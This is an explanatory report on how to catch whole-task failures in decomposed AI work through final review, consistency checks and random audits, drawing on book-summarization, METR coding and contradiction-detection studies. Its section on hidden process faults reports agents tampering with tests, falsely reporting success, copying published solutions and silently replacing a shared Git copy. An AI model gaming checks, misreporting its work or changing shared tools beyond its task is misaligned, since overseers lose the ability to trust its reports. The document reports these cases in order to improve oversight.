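# Reviewing the Whole After Checking the Parts: Final Review, Consistency Checks and Random Audits of Decomposed AI Work

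## How a task can fail when every part has passed its check

Decomposition means splitting a large task into subtasks that workers do, and reviewers usually check, separately. Engineers and managers have long organised work this way. It is now also common for long jobs given to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan a step, carry it out with software tools, examine the result and repeat. Several proposals for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot judge directly also rely on decomposition. A known weakness is that every part can pass its own check while the finished product fails, or while the product looks fine but something went badly wrong in making it. A *whole-task failure* is a fault of either kind that no check on a part detects.

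### Why overseers split tasks

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, say that people cannot check some work directly because checking it takes too long or needs expertise they lack. Their example, summarising a whole sub-field of science, has both problems. Checking whether each sentence of the summary is accurate is easier, but every sentence can be accurate and the summary can still be a poor guide to the field. The OpenAI team worked with books averaging more than 100,000 words, and estimated that each judgement of a summary would cost over fifty times as much if people had to read the entire book first. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that checking a piece of legal work takes a qualified practitioner.

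Volume has since made matters worse. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged as of May 2026, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the line count overstates the gain in productivity, but it is the right measure for reviewers, who have to read the lines. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that volume threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI work becomes too difficult for experts to follow. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who admits he hardly looks at raw code any more.

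So overseers check the work in pieces. In the scheme that Wu and colleagues describe, a person breaks the parent task into simpler subtasks whose answers would help someone judge the parent task. The person can split those again until the smallest are easy enough to do or to check. For example, a research report on climate change interventions might require a list of the most promising ones, which might in turn require an estimate of how much good it does to reduce food waste.

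The resulting tree can be very large. In 2026 Anthropic had a thousand agents write a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. For the hardest part, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), about 750 of them built a tree of 2,418 subtasks up to ten levels deep. Most work has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, which tested every result before it counted and then tested the complete proof, so errors in how the pieces fit together could not go undetected.

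Most research, legal and office work has no proof checker like Lean. For such work, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the hope that people can judge the easier subtasks and that their judgements will carry over to the main task. Whether they do depends on how the task is divided. Common problems, according to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), are that some tasks do not divide cleanly and that subtasks can be under-specified or lose their context.

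### A small example from an office

A company wants to know which of its software subscriptions to cancel. One worker lists the subscriptions from the finance department's workbook, a second converts every contract to a monthly cost, and a third counts how often staff use each tool. In a *subtask check*, a reviewer tests or judges each piece against its own instructions. The list matches the workbook, the arithmetic is right, and the login counts are correct. Someone then joins the three results into a recommendation, the *assembled output*.

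The recommendation can still be bad. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), from which this example is adapted, describes three ways this can happen. An annual contract renews automatically next week, the deadline the exercise is about, but a monthly figure hides the renewal. Some subscriptions are missing from the workbook because employees pay for them with their own cards. Most activity on one tool comes from service accounts (logins that belong to software, not people). The worker who pulled the usage data noticed this but passed on only the human logins, so a heavily used tool looks dormant.

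The same gap appears in other work that scores both the parts and the whole. In Wu and colleagues' study of book summarization, raters judged each summary only against the text the model had been given directly, which at higher levels of the tree was other summaries rather than the book. Ratings of the full-book summaries were significantly lower than ratings of any subtask. According to the survey *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), AI travel planners often meet most of the individual constraints on a trip but fail on the plan as a whole. Coding agents can similarly pass checks they wrote themselves and fall short on the full task. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), an agent rebuilding a database tool stopped with 47% of the hidden tests passing.

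Arithmetic explains part of this gap. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) treats a sales-tax decision as five subtasks that must all be right. If each is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five are right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Real errors are rarely independent, so the true figure can be higher or lower. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that, at 95% reliability per step, thirteen steps is the longest chain that can still be guaranteed at least an even chance of having no errors.

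Better workers and subtask checks that catch more errors reduce that kind of loss. Other failures would still occur even if every subtask check worked exactly as intended.

### The four-hop question

In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) trace one such failure step by step. Their question concerned the continent on which Ignacio Esparza was born. An Italian navigator had explored its east coast on England's behalf, and the agent had to name that navigator's son. This is a "four-hop" question, one that takes four linked facts to answer: Esparza comes from Guadalajara in Mexico, Mexico is in North America, John Cabot explored that continent's eastern coast for England, and his son was Sebastian Cabot.

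The agent, running on a small language model, first wrote a plan of four subtasks. The plan passed automatic checks on its form, such as one that no step refers to a missing step. The agent then worked through the plan.

| Subtask | What it returned | Subtask check | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the region where Esparza was born | Guadalajara, Jalisco, Mexico | Passed | Yes |
| 2. Find a navigator whose child's name has a link to the region from step 1 | Giovanni Battista Caviglia | Passed | No |
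| 3. Find who explored the east coast of the region from step 2 | Lieutenant James Cook | Passed | No, because step 2 was wrong |
| 4. Find the navigator who bears the name from step 3 | Nothing; the agent searched until its budget ran out | Nothing to check | No answer |

The subtask checks used simple program logic to test whether a result was non-empty, whether it was the right type of thing, whether the search tool had worked without error, and whether the result appeared in a paragraph the agent had retrieved. Guadalajara is a place, Caviglia and Cook are people, and all three names appeared in the source paragraphs. The last test is weak because the benchmark supplies twenty paragraphs per question, of which about four support the answer and the rest are meant to mislead. A further check on the final answer never ran because the agent never gave an answer.

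The chain went wrong at step 2, and step 3 relied on the mistake, but the more basic fault is in the plan. Step 3 refers to the east coast of "the region from step 2", but step 2 is meant to identify a navigator, not a region. The plan has no step for identifying the continent, and its last step is to identify a navigator, although the original question was about a son.

Comparing two labels would have exposed this. Step 2 produces a person and step 3 needs a region, so a few lines of code could have rejected the chain at step 3, without calling a language model, and sent the agent back to make a new plan. If step 2 had produced a region, but the wrong one, the labels would have matched, and a person or a model would have had to judge the meaning. Afoud and Wu specified the label comparison but did not build it, so the rejection at step 3 is an inference from the record. None of the set-ups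 they built solved this question.

A stricter check on step 3 would not have helped, because a checker who sees only step 3 and its result cannot tell whether the region handed over from step 2 was the one the question needed. Li and colleagues prove that if two situations leave the same record, a monitor that reads only that record must give the same verdict in both. At step 2, however, a checker who looked for a source connecting Caviglia with Guadalajara might have stopped the chain. People who think better subtask checks are enough have cases like this in mind.

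### Seven classes of failure

Whole-task failures fall into seven classes. Two of them come from the split.

In a *wrong split*, the subtasks do not add up to the goal even if workers do all of them well, for instance because nobody was given one of the requirements. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of the records of AI agents building software in teams, describes a lead agent that divided a code package among five helpers but gave none of them the core module. The resulting package passed none of the official tests.

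A *lost global property* is the failure of something only the whole can have, such as coherence, overall speed or a theme spread across a text. Wu and colleagues observe that signs of growing love or resentment in a novel may each be too slight for a chapter summary. The summary of the book then misses a main theme.

Four more classes arise in the joining, when one piece meets another.

- An *interface mismatch* occurs when two pieces assume different things about how they connect. In the coding study by Li and colleagues, one agent wrote a function that returned file permissions as an integer, while the agent writing the tests expected a string such as "755".
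- A *contradiction* occurs when two or more pieces make claims that cannot all be true. One section of the subscription review might list a tool as unused since spring while another shows it running every night. Software has a close relative of this, which Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, calls split-brain design: according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, two planning agents would unknowingly build the same idea in two places and in different ways.
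- An *inherited error* is a wrong early result that a worker passes on and that later pieces build on correctly. In the sales-tax case, one wrong classification can bias the jurisdiction, the rate and the exemptions that follow from it.
- *Correlated support* occurs when pieces of evidence share an assumption and someone combines them as if they were independent. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers which each suggest that a new AI model is not secretly pursuing a hidden goal, and which all rely on the same theory of how such models behave.

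Correlated support is perhaps the least intuitive of these, because it can make the whole fail even when no piece contains a mistake. Suppose each of the ten papers has a one-in-five chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If the papers are all right or all wrong depending on the shared theory, the chance is still one in five. A reviewer who checks the papers one at a time may find each of them sound, with its uncertainty honestly stated, without learning which of the two numbers applies.

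The seventh class, the *hidden process fault*, arises from how the work is done. The output looks right, but an agent obtained it by cheating or with harmful side effects. For example, an agent that cannot solve a problem may tamper with the test so that it passes. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Those tasks leave an agent no honest way to succeed, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday work, but they do show that agents will cheat or report false success. As an example of a side effect, one agent in the coding study by Li and colleagues replaced the shared copy of Git, the program that tracks versions of code, and the change went undetected when later steps in the same run used the altered copy.

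These classes of failure overlap. The four-hop chain began as a wrong split and became an inherited error, and an interface mismatch often occurs because nobody wrote down how the parts should connect when the task was split.

### Three checks to add

An overseer can keep the subtask checks and add another layer of review. The three options for this layer differ in what the reviewer looks at.

In a *final review*, a reviewer judges the assembled output against the original goal. The reviewer of the subscription report reads the recommendation and considers whether it specifies what the company should cancel and by when.

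A *consistency check* compares two or more pieces with each other without considering the goal. For example, a reviewer can compare the person that step 2 produced with the region that step 3 needed without knowing that the question was about the Cabots.

A *deep audit* examines a few randomly chosen tasks from start to finish. The auditor reads the complete *trajectory* (the record of everything the agent read, wrote and did), the sources and the output. Sampling saves labour but leaves most tasks unread. Bodkin and colleagues accept the same trade-off in their own scheme, in which auditors question staff about selected pieces of AI-written work, because a sample can expose a systematic failure without anyone examining everything.

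Cursor has tried something close to this division, giving one reviewer a worker's full transcript, another only the output, and a third only the codebase. The Decoder reports that no single reviewer caught everything, and that reliability rose when Cursor combined reviewers whose mistakes were unrelated.

Each of the three checks can be judged by what it catches and what resources it requires. The *detection rate* measures what a check catches. It is the share of real failures that the check reports when someone applies it to them. A check may have a high rate for one class of failure and a rate near zero for another, so a single overall figure can mislead.

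Overseers split tasks to save labour, so it matters how long the final review takes. The *saving from decomposition* is the time needed to check the whole task directly minus the time needed for the subtask checks. If a direct check would take 100 hours and the subtask checks take 20, the saving is 80 hours. A 40-hour final review uses up half of that. If the final review amounts to reading everything again, it takes 100 hours and brings the total to 120, which is more than the direct check would have taken.

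## The case for reviewing the finished whole

The main argument for a final review is that it checks the work against what the user asked for. Subtask checks rely on instructions written before the work began, when somebody had to guess what the goal would require. If the instructions left something out, even careful subtask checks will miss it. In the subscription example, nobody's instructions mentioned renewal dates. A manager who reads the finished recommendation next to the original request at least has a chance to ask when each contract renews.

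Another argument for final review is that some qualities exist only in the whole. If a web page loads ten components one after another and each takes its full limit of half a second, the page takes five seconds. An engineer could prevent this by limiting each component to a tenth of a second, because loading times add up. A report's coherence can't be divided among ten authors in this way. The more users care about qualities like coherence, the stronger the case for final review.

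### What the reviewer receives and decides

The reviewer starts with the goal in the user's own words, because a planner's restatement can omit a requirement. In the four-hop example, the question was about a son, but the agent's plan ended with a search for a navigator. The reviewer also gets the assembled output, and the sources if accuracy matters. Without the sources, a reviewer can judge whether a report is coherent but can't verify its facts.

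The organiser of the review should withhold the results of the subtask checks from the reviewer. A reviewer who knows that forty pieces have passed may read less carefully, and the review would then add little to the earlier checks. Hiding who or what produced the work also helps. To compare several candidate outputs, the organiser can use the method in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), which gives a language model judge the source document and six summaries in random order, labelled only with letters. A model may also favour its own writing. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) tests for this by having GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 each judge both its own summaries and the other model's.

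A single overall score is hard to act on, so reviewers usually score several qualities as well. In the OpenAI study of book summaries, Wu and colleagues asked raters for an overall score from 1 to 7 and for separate scores on coverage, accuracy, coherence and abstraction. Abstraction meant describing larger arcs and themes instead of listing events. Raters judged each summary relative to its length, because otherwise they might have preferred longer ones. The instructions in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* describe what points on the scale mean. For example, a summary earns the top mark for informativeness only if it omits nothing that would change the reader's understanding of the source.

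If the reviewer rejects the work, someone has to find out which piece, or which decision about how to split the task, caused the problem. A single bad piece goes back to its worker. A missing requirement needs a new subtask, and if the structure is muddled, the pieces have to be joined again. The revised version also needs a final review, since fixing one part can break another.

### A book summary built from summaries

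OpenAI's experiment in summarising books is the original case for this kind of review. A program cut each book into roughly 200 passages of about 600 tokens each (a token is a short word or part of a word), and a version of the language model GPT-3 summarised each passage. The program then joined these summaries in groups of ten to thirteen and the model summarised each group, repeating this until one summary of the whole book remained, usually after three rounds of merging.

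Raters compared each summary only with the text directly below it in the tree, so a mistake in a bottom-level summary became part of the text they used to judge the summary above it.

The team tested the finished product on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a website for readers' reviews, none of which the model had seen in training. Two raters read each book in full, which took over twelve hours on average. Each wrote a summary, then scored the model's summaries and the other rater's. Raters agreed nearly 80% of the time about the relative quality of the model's summaries, so the scores reflect more than personal taste. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received 6 out of 7, and over 15% received 5, but on average its summaries were still significantly worse than human-written ones.

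Wu and colleagues attribute the gap between the full-book scores and the higher subtask scores to errors that accumulate from level to level. The gap could also come from a change in the standard of comparison, since subtask raters worked from a short text and the final raters had read the whole novel. The two causes can't be separated using the scores alone. Either way, an overseer who saw only the subtask scores would have had a higher opinion of the system than the raters who had read the books.

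Some of the faults came from too little context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice* a character asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that the character had asked for "her hand in marriage". A rater with the same passage would have had no reason to object. Anyone who had read the chapter would notice the error, so a subtask check with a little more context would have been enough to catch it without a final review.

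Other faults were harder to catch in the summaries of individual parts. In one summary of Suzanne Redfearn's novel *In an Instant*, a girl called Mo dies in a camper crash and later watches her mother at a wedding. In the book, the girl who dies is Finn. Readers rated that summary 2 out of 7. A summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Mystery novels are difficult for a related reason. An early detail may look trivial until the ending shows why it mattered, and by then the summary of the early chapter has left it out.

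The summaries also lacked coherence. Many read like lists of events from the book, whereas a person would have told a connected story. The thinly spread signs of love or resentment mentioned earlier are an extreme case of the same loss. A summariser who leaves out each sign has still summarised that passage properly, and the rater is right to approve the result.

Wu and colleagues propose a remedy that would do part of the final review within the tree of summaries. Raters would judge every summary against the part of the book it covers, using the lower summaries as an aid and turning to the original text when those summaries were confusing or contradicted each other. The team did not try this because its models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, and because the change would have complicated the software and made the raters' work harder.

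Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, later tested a related idea for writing summaries. They gave the model passages from the source each time it merged summaries, so that it no longer depended entirely on its own earlier text. They tested two sizes of the Llama 3.1 model on 151 sets of US court documents and 194 recent books, all above 100,000 tokens. A version with source passages scored best on all but one measure of faithfulness and quality. The measures were all automatic, so we don't know how a reader of the books would have scored the summaries. The results do suggest that merging without the source caused some of the damage, and that better access to the source can reduce such damage before the final review.

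### Merging and coherence

In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that merging summaries of separate pieces gave more coherent results than working through a book from beginning to end. They had GPT-4 summarise 100 newly published books in both ways. In hierarchical merging, the model summarised chunks separately and then merged the summaries, much as in the OpenAI experiment. In incremental updating, the model read the chunks in order and kept revising one running summary.

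Four experienced proofreaders then read the summaries without the books, marked every confusing passage and wrote a question about it. They marked 840 errors in the incrementally updated summaries and 353 in the merged ones. When the proofreaders checked a sample of one another's marks, they accepted about 80% as real problems. The errors fell into eight types.

| Error type | What the reader meets | Updating: errors per 100 sentences | Merging: errors per 100 sentences |
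|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | A person, place or thing appears without explanation | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Event omission | An event lacks key details | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Causal omission | A reason or motive is missing | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Discontinuity | The story jumps in time or perspective | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Duplication | The same information comes twice | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Salience | A detail has no bearing on the main plot | 1.4 | 1.0 |
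| Inconsistency | Two statements conflict | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Language | Grammar is wrong or wording is ambiguous | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The updated summaries had more errors partly because they were longer, but they also had more per hundred sentences, about 22 against 13 for the merged summaries. Merging did better on every type of error except inconsistency, where it was very slightly worse. In one inconsistent summary, the hero arranges for his brother to marry a woman the proofreader identified as their mother.

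Chang and colleagues think updating did worse because it is more complicated. At each step, the model has to decide what to add, what to discard and whether to reorganise the summary. Their results with Claude 2 fit this explanation. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, 78.6% of the sentences in its updated summaries had no coherence errors. With chunks of 88,000 tokens, which required far fewer updates, the figure rose to 90.9%, just above the 90.3% for merging.

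A count of coherence errors doesn't measure everything a reader wants from a summary. When the same four people compared pairs of summaries, they preferred the updated ones for level of detail in 83% of cases and the merged ones in 11%. Their overall preference was much closer, 54% for merging and 44% for updating, because some of them cared more about detail than about coherence. Only someone who knows what the summary is for can decide which matters more, which is a reason to keep an overall judgement in the final review alongside the separate scores.

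### Models that can take in a whole book

Much of this history reflects the small amount of text that models could once handle. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026), a study of novel summaries, used only models that accept more than 500,000 tokens, about 250 times the limit in the OpenAI experiment. Such models can summarise most novels without splitting them. They can also process a book and its summary together, which removes the main technical obstacle to judging higher-level summaries against the source.

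A model given a whole text can still summarise it unevenly. Hicke and colleagues had nine models summarise 150 novels averaging about 147,000 tokens, and matched each sentence of each summary to the chapters it described. They did the same with Wikipedia's plot summaries for comparison. GPT-5.4 left out 17% of chapters on average, compared with 22% for the human writers. The other eight models left out more than the humans did. Most of the models gave too much space to the endings, and did so more strongly when they had the full text than when they had only the title and author. The older OpenAI model instead focused too much on early material.

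Wikipedia's editors are not the final authority on what matters in a novel, and an ending may deserve extra space. But if the tilt toward the ending is a fault, it is a fault of the summary as a whole. A checker who reads one sentence at a time will miss it, because every sentence can be accurate. Final review can therefore find faults even when nobody has split the task.

*LongNovel* (2026) starts from the observation that larger input limits do not by themselves stop models from inventing details. It tests whether models can spot false statements in summaries of long stretches of novels. Models have also had trouble reviewing long works. In *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025), models that judged an entire book in one pass gave ratings that correlated poorly with people's.

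### Code that passes its tests

Software allows a more direct comparison between checking work against fixed criteria and judging the finished work. Programmers often write automatic tests that run a piece of code and compare the result with the expected one. On a shared project, an experienced developer called a maintainer also reads each proposed change, or pull request, and decides whether to merge it into the main codebase. METR, a research organisation that measures the capabilities and risks of AI systems, has twice compared the two standards.

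The earlier comparison, in METR's *Research Update* (2025), was small. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. In 38% of attempts, its code passed all the tests that the original human developers had written for the task, which the agent had not seen. METR staff then checked 15 of its pull requests for wrong or missing core functions, too few tests, poor documentation, bad formatting, and other problems of code quality. They judged none fit to merge as it stood.

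Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests. All four came with too few tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its core function that the developers' tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one. The tasks had taken the original developers 1.3 hours on average, so about a third of the work was still undone when the tests passed. These estimates are rough and come from only four cases, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

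METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a much stronger study. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems with automated tests that grade each solution. Four active maintainers from three of the projects in the set reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each change. They either accepted the change or requested revisions, and gave a main reason for any rejection: the change did not solve the problem, broke other code, or was too low in quality.

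METR also slipped in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR used that figure as the baseline, so a model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader, and the maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

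The difference looks larger when METR expresses it as a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon was about 50 minutes when the automatic grader judged the work and about 8 minutes when the maintainers did. Few of the problems in the set are very short or very long, so both estimates involve some extrapolation.

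It is debatable how far this supports final review of decomposed work. The human changes in the sample altered only about 17 lines of code on average, so the maintainers could read everything, which a reviewer of a large assembled product often cannot. Many rejections concerned style and project conventions, and a team could check for some of those separately. Rejections because a change broke other code are more relevant, since that fault lies in how a piece fits with the rest. The models were also older, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and had no chance to respond to criticism. METR says better prompting might fix many of the problems.

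The maintainers could not run the projects' usual tests, so METR told them that the changes had passed an automatic grader. Knowing this probably made them more lenient, and reviewers in a strict final review would not be told it. Even so, the maintainers rejected roughly half of the changes.

In the human baseline, maintainers rejected almost a third of the changes that their own projects had once accepted, which suggests that a rejection in final review is weak evidence of a serious fault. The maintainers seem to have disagreed mostly about finishing touches, since they rated around 85% of the human changes as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable. A team that sends work back after every rejection will spend some of its time fixing work that another reviewer would have passed.

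### Faults that a final review misses

Final reviewers also make the opposite mistake and pass work that contains errors. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) suggests that people often pass a summary because most of it is right, even though by the usual definition one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful to its source. The researchers used four collections of summaries that people had judged as a whole to be faithful or unfaithful, and had five language models grade the sentences individually. They then tested whether the human verdicts were closer to the strict rule or to the average of the sentence grades. The average was the better match for all five models in two collections, and for three of the five in the other two.

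To confirm this, Zhang and colleagues picked out summaries that people had called faithful but all five models had flagged as unfaithful. These made up between 2% and 40% of the approved summaries, depending on the collection. An annotator compared 78 of the disputed sentences with the sources and found that 61 were unsupported. The summaries averaged between two and nine sentences. Reviewers of a long report have many more sentences to average over, so they may well do worse, although this study did not test that. An overseer who relied on final review alone would lose the subtask checks, which are better at catching small local errors.

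Judging the whole also does little to locate a fault. This is easier with the OpenAI tree than with a finished text that has no record of its parts, because a reviewer can trace a false statement from the final summary down to the passage it came from. For a book of about 200 passages, that means looking through some twenty short summaries along one branch. An omission is harder to trace. Nothing in the final summary of *A Promised Land* shows where the presidency was dropped, and a summary that reads like a list of events may have no single faulty piece to send back.

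A fault in how the work was done may leave no trace in the output. In METR's 2025 study the projects were public, and in several attempts the agent found the human developer's finished solution online. METR excluded those attempts, then examined the other attempts at the same tasks and found a few more cases. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the same problem in longer work, where some runs that appeared successful had in fact hacked the evaluation or cheated in some other way. A maintainer who sees only the finished code cannot tell whether the agent copied the solution or worked it out, and the copied code may well be better.

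## The case for checking the pieces against one another

A final reviewer has to know what the work is for and read enough of it to judge the whole, but a checker can find some faults just by comparing two pieces. Suppose one clause of a contract sends all disputes to arbitration in Singapore, and another clause many pages later gives a Tokyo court exclusive jurisdiction over termination. Anyone who reads the two clauses side by side can see the conflict, without knowing what the parties wanted or reading the rest of the contract. It is also usually easier to decide whether two pieces can both hold than whether the whole is any good.

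Checking subtasks separately is a poor way to find such faults. The contract comes from an experiment in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026), in which Fukui planted sixteen contradictions in four long documents. Each contradiction was between two distant sections, neither of which was wrong by itself. Ten AI systems reviewed the documents both as a single reader with the full text and as five workers who each had a few sections and whose reviews were combined into one report. Nine of the systems could do the job as single readers, finding between 62% and 79% of the contradictions. As five workers, the same nine found between 0% and 26%. Even the best of them, Claude Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning, lost about two-thirds of its detection rate.

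Before submitting the paper, Fukui found that the section labels given to the workers did not match the documents. In a smaller re-run with correct labels, detection by Opus 4.7 (without extended reasoning) still fell from 87.5% to 15%, so the wrong labels did not cause the drop. In one run from the main experiment, the workers' private notes described quite accurately how the contract's sections combined to favour one party, yet the combined report flagged none of the four contradictions. Someone has to be assigned to compare sections and report what they find.

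Consistency checks also work when nobody knows the right answer. For this reason, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed using them to test systems more capable than their overseers. If some questions are related in a known way, their true answers must be related in a known way too. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the answers break the rule, at least one is wrong, although the check doesn't show which.

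Researchers ran consistency checks on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. Turning or mirroring a board with no pawns and no castling rights does not change who is winning. Leela scores positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), and in 0.09% of 200,000 such positions its score moved by more than half a point when they turned the board. A search for bad cases found up to nine times more failures than random sampling. The language models of the time did worse. GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail after the researchers added crimes to the suspect's record.

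Those models are long out of date, but the logic still holds. A broken rule proves that a system has made an error, but the system may follow every rule and still be wrong throughout. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes an algorithm that adjusts a forecaster's probabilities to fit a list of such rules, but the adjusted forecasts could still be inaccurate.

### What a checker can compare

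The easiest comparisons to run are of form. A program can test whether one piece produces the type of input the next piece requires, which would have stopped the four-hop chain. It can also test whether references point to something that exists, as Afoud and Wu's plan checks do. The same test can catch a report that cites an appendix nobody wrote.

Numbers can also be compared by checking that totals match their parts. *FinAuditing* (2025), a test of AI models on company filings, gives the example of a corporation that reports $100 million in cash in its summary while the detailed disclosures add up to $95 million. If the figures are in labelled tables, a spreadsheet formula is enough. If they are scattered through prose, a person or a model has to find them and work out which ones belong together. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) show a report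 whose text gives growth in passenger numbers as 10.9% while its own table gives 5.7%. To verify calculation errors for their study, they had the model write out the formula instead of judging the result directly. That seems sensible for consistency checks too, since a program can then do the arithmetic.

Figures and images can also contradict text. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025) collects 384 inconsistencies from 353 papers at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and mismatches between a figure and the text are among the most common. In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026), a model compares a radiology report with evidence from the image. The test set contains equal numbers of consistent and inconsistent items, arranged so that neither the report nor the image evidence alone reveals which are which. Systems given only one of the two scored exactly 50%, the same as guessing.

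Contradictions in ordinary prose take the most work to find. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical procedure. A language model reads a story five times, each time extracting one kind of claim that might contradict another, such as facts about characters or the timeline. It then compares the claims in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. For each contradiction, it records the two quotations, their positions in the text and its reasoning, so a person can check the verdict without rereading the story.

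In the stories that Li and colleagues studied, a geographical contradiction came on average 31% of the story's length after the fact it contradicted, and contradictory dates were almost as far apart. For slips in narrative perspective, the average gap was only about 5%. A checker who compared each chapter only with its neighbours would therefore catch the slips in perspective but miss many of the other contradictions.

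### Free rules and paid judges

Afoud and Wu use a small software repair to show where this kind of check belongs. They invented the example and did not run it. Users complain that a program's timestamps lose their time-zone offset. A planner decides that two files must change, the serializer (which writes timestamps out) and the parser (which reads them back in). It also sets a contract between them that requires every timestamp to carry an offset. A worker receives one edit, the contract and the tests for that edit, but not the users' complaint or the rest of the code.

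The edit passes its own tests. The controller, an ordinary program that manages the work, then runs the project's remaining tests, and three of them fail because they were written for the old format. More work on the edit would not help, since it already follows its instructions. The controller sends the job back to the planner, and workers redo only the edits that depend on the revised contract. Checking the original goal takes a separate test and a judgement of whether the repair fixes the complaint.

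Afoud and Wu call the remaining tests in this example gates, which are checks written as ordinary program logic. A gate doesn't call a language model, so they count it as free, and it gives the same result every time. But it misses any error its rule does not cover. A judge is a call to a language model with one question that no gate can answer, such as whether the evidence supports the answer. In their design, the gate runs first and the judge checks only what passes.

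A pilot study tested part of this design in 47 runs on five questions, with a small language model. Gates rejected 24 attempts, and 8 of those rejections led to a correction. Judges rejected 3, and 1 led to a correction. A correction meant that the next attempt gave a different answer that passed, so it was not necessarily right. Both rates are one in three, but with only three rejections by judges, this tells us very little about how good judges are. Gates made most of the rejections partly because they came first, and because a model this small makes many errors of form.

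The judges were also at a disadvantage because the same model did the work and judged it. A separate judge of plans rejected all five plans it saw, typically because the plan did not guarantee that two things would turn out to be the same. The planner could not meet this requirement, since no plan can guarantee what a search will return. The judges made one useful catch, an answer that consisted of an unfilled placeholder. Afoud and Wu later found that three lines of code could detect this, and they suggest running a judge while building a system and adding gates for the errors it repeatedly catches. But gates can't replace judges for some errors. In less formal trials with larger models, they saw a judge reject fluent answers that passed every gate, for example because the evidence concerned a different person.

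None of these figures measures consistency checking itself. The gates and judges in the pilot checked either a plan or an individual answer. Afoud and Wu also designed a check at the level of integration, where results are combined, but did not build it because question answering involves assembling nothing larger than a short string. They intend to test it on code.

The pilot offers weak evidence that the missing check matters. One of twelve runs that carried out a plan gave the right answer, compared with twelve of fifteen runs that treated the question as a single task. Afoud and Wu attribute this to splitting work without checking how the parts combine. But four subtasks also had to share a budget of twelve steps, and an integration check would not have fixed the resulting limit of three steps each, which left no room to retry a failed search.

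### How many contradictions checkers find

Better evidence on detection comes from studies of documents and large collections. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, built an agent that takes one fact from Wikipedia and searches the rest of the encyclopedia for anything that contradicts it. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, looked for conflicts among the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. Under one rule, a model that is transforming text for another program should add no comments. Under another, it should point out false premises. Both rules apply when a developer wants an automatic translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand".

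| What the checker examined | Checker | Share of faults found | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray reports against image evidence (*Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*) | Model trained for the task | 97.7% | About 99% |
| Stories with planted contradictions (Li and colleagues) | General language model | 55% | 88% |
| The same stories | Professional writers | 17% | About 79% |
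| Reasoning errors in financial documents (He and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 57% | 28% |
| The same type of error | People | 44% | 85% |
| Random Wikipedia facts (Semnani and colleagues) | AI agent | Unknown | 52% (23 of 44) |
| Rules in the Model Spec (Xie and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | Unknown | 38% (5 of 13) |

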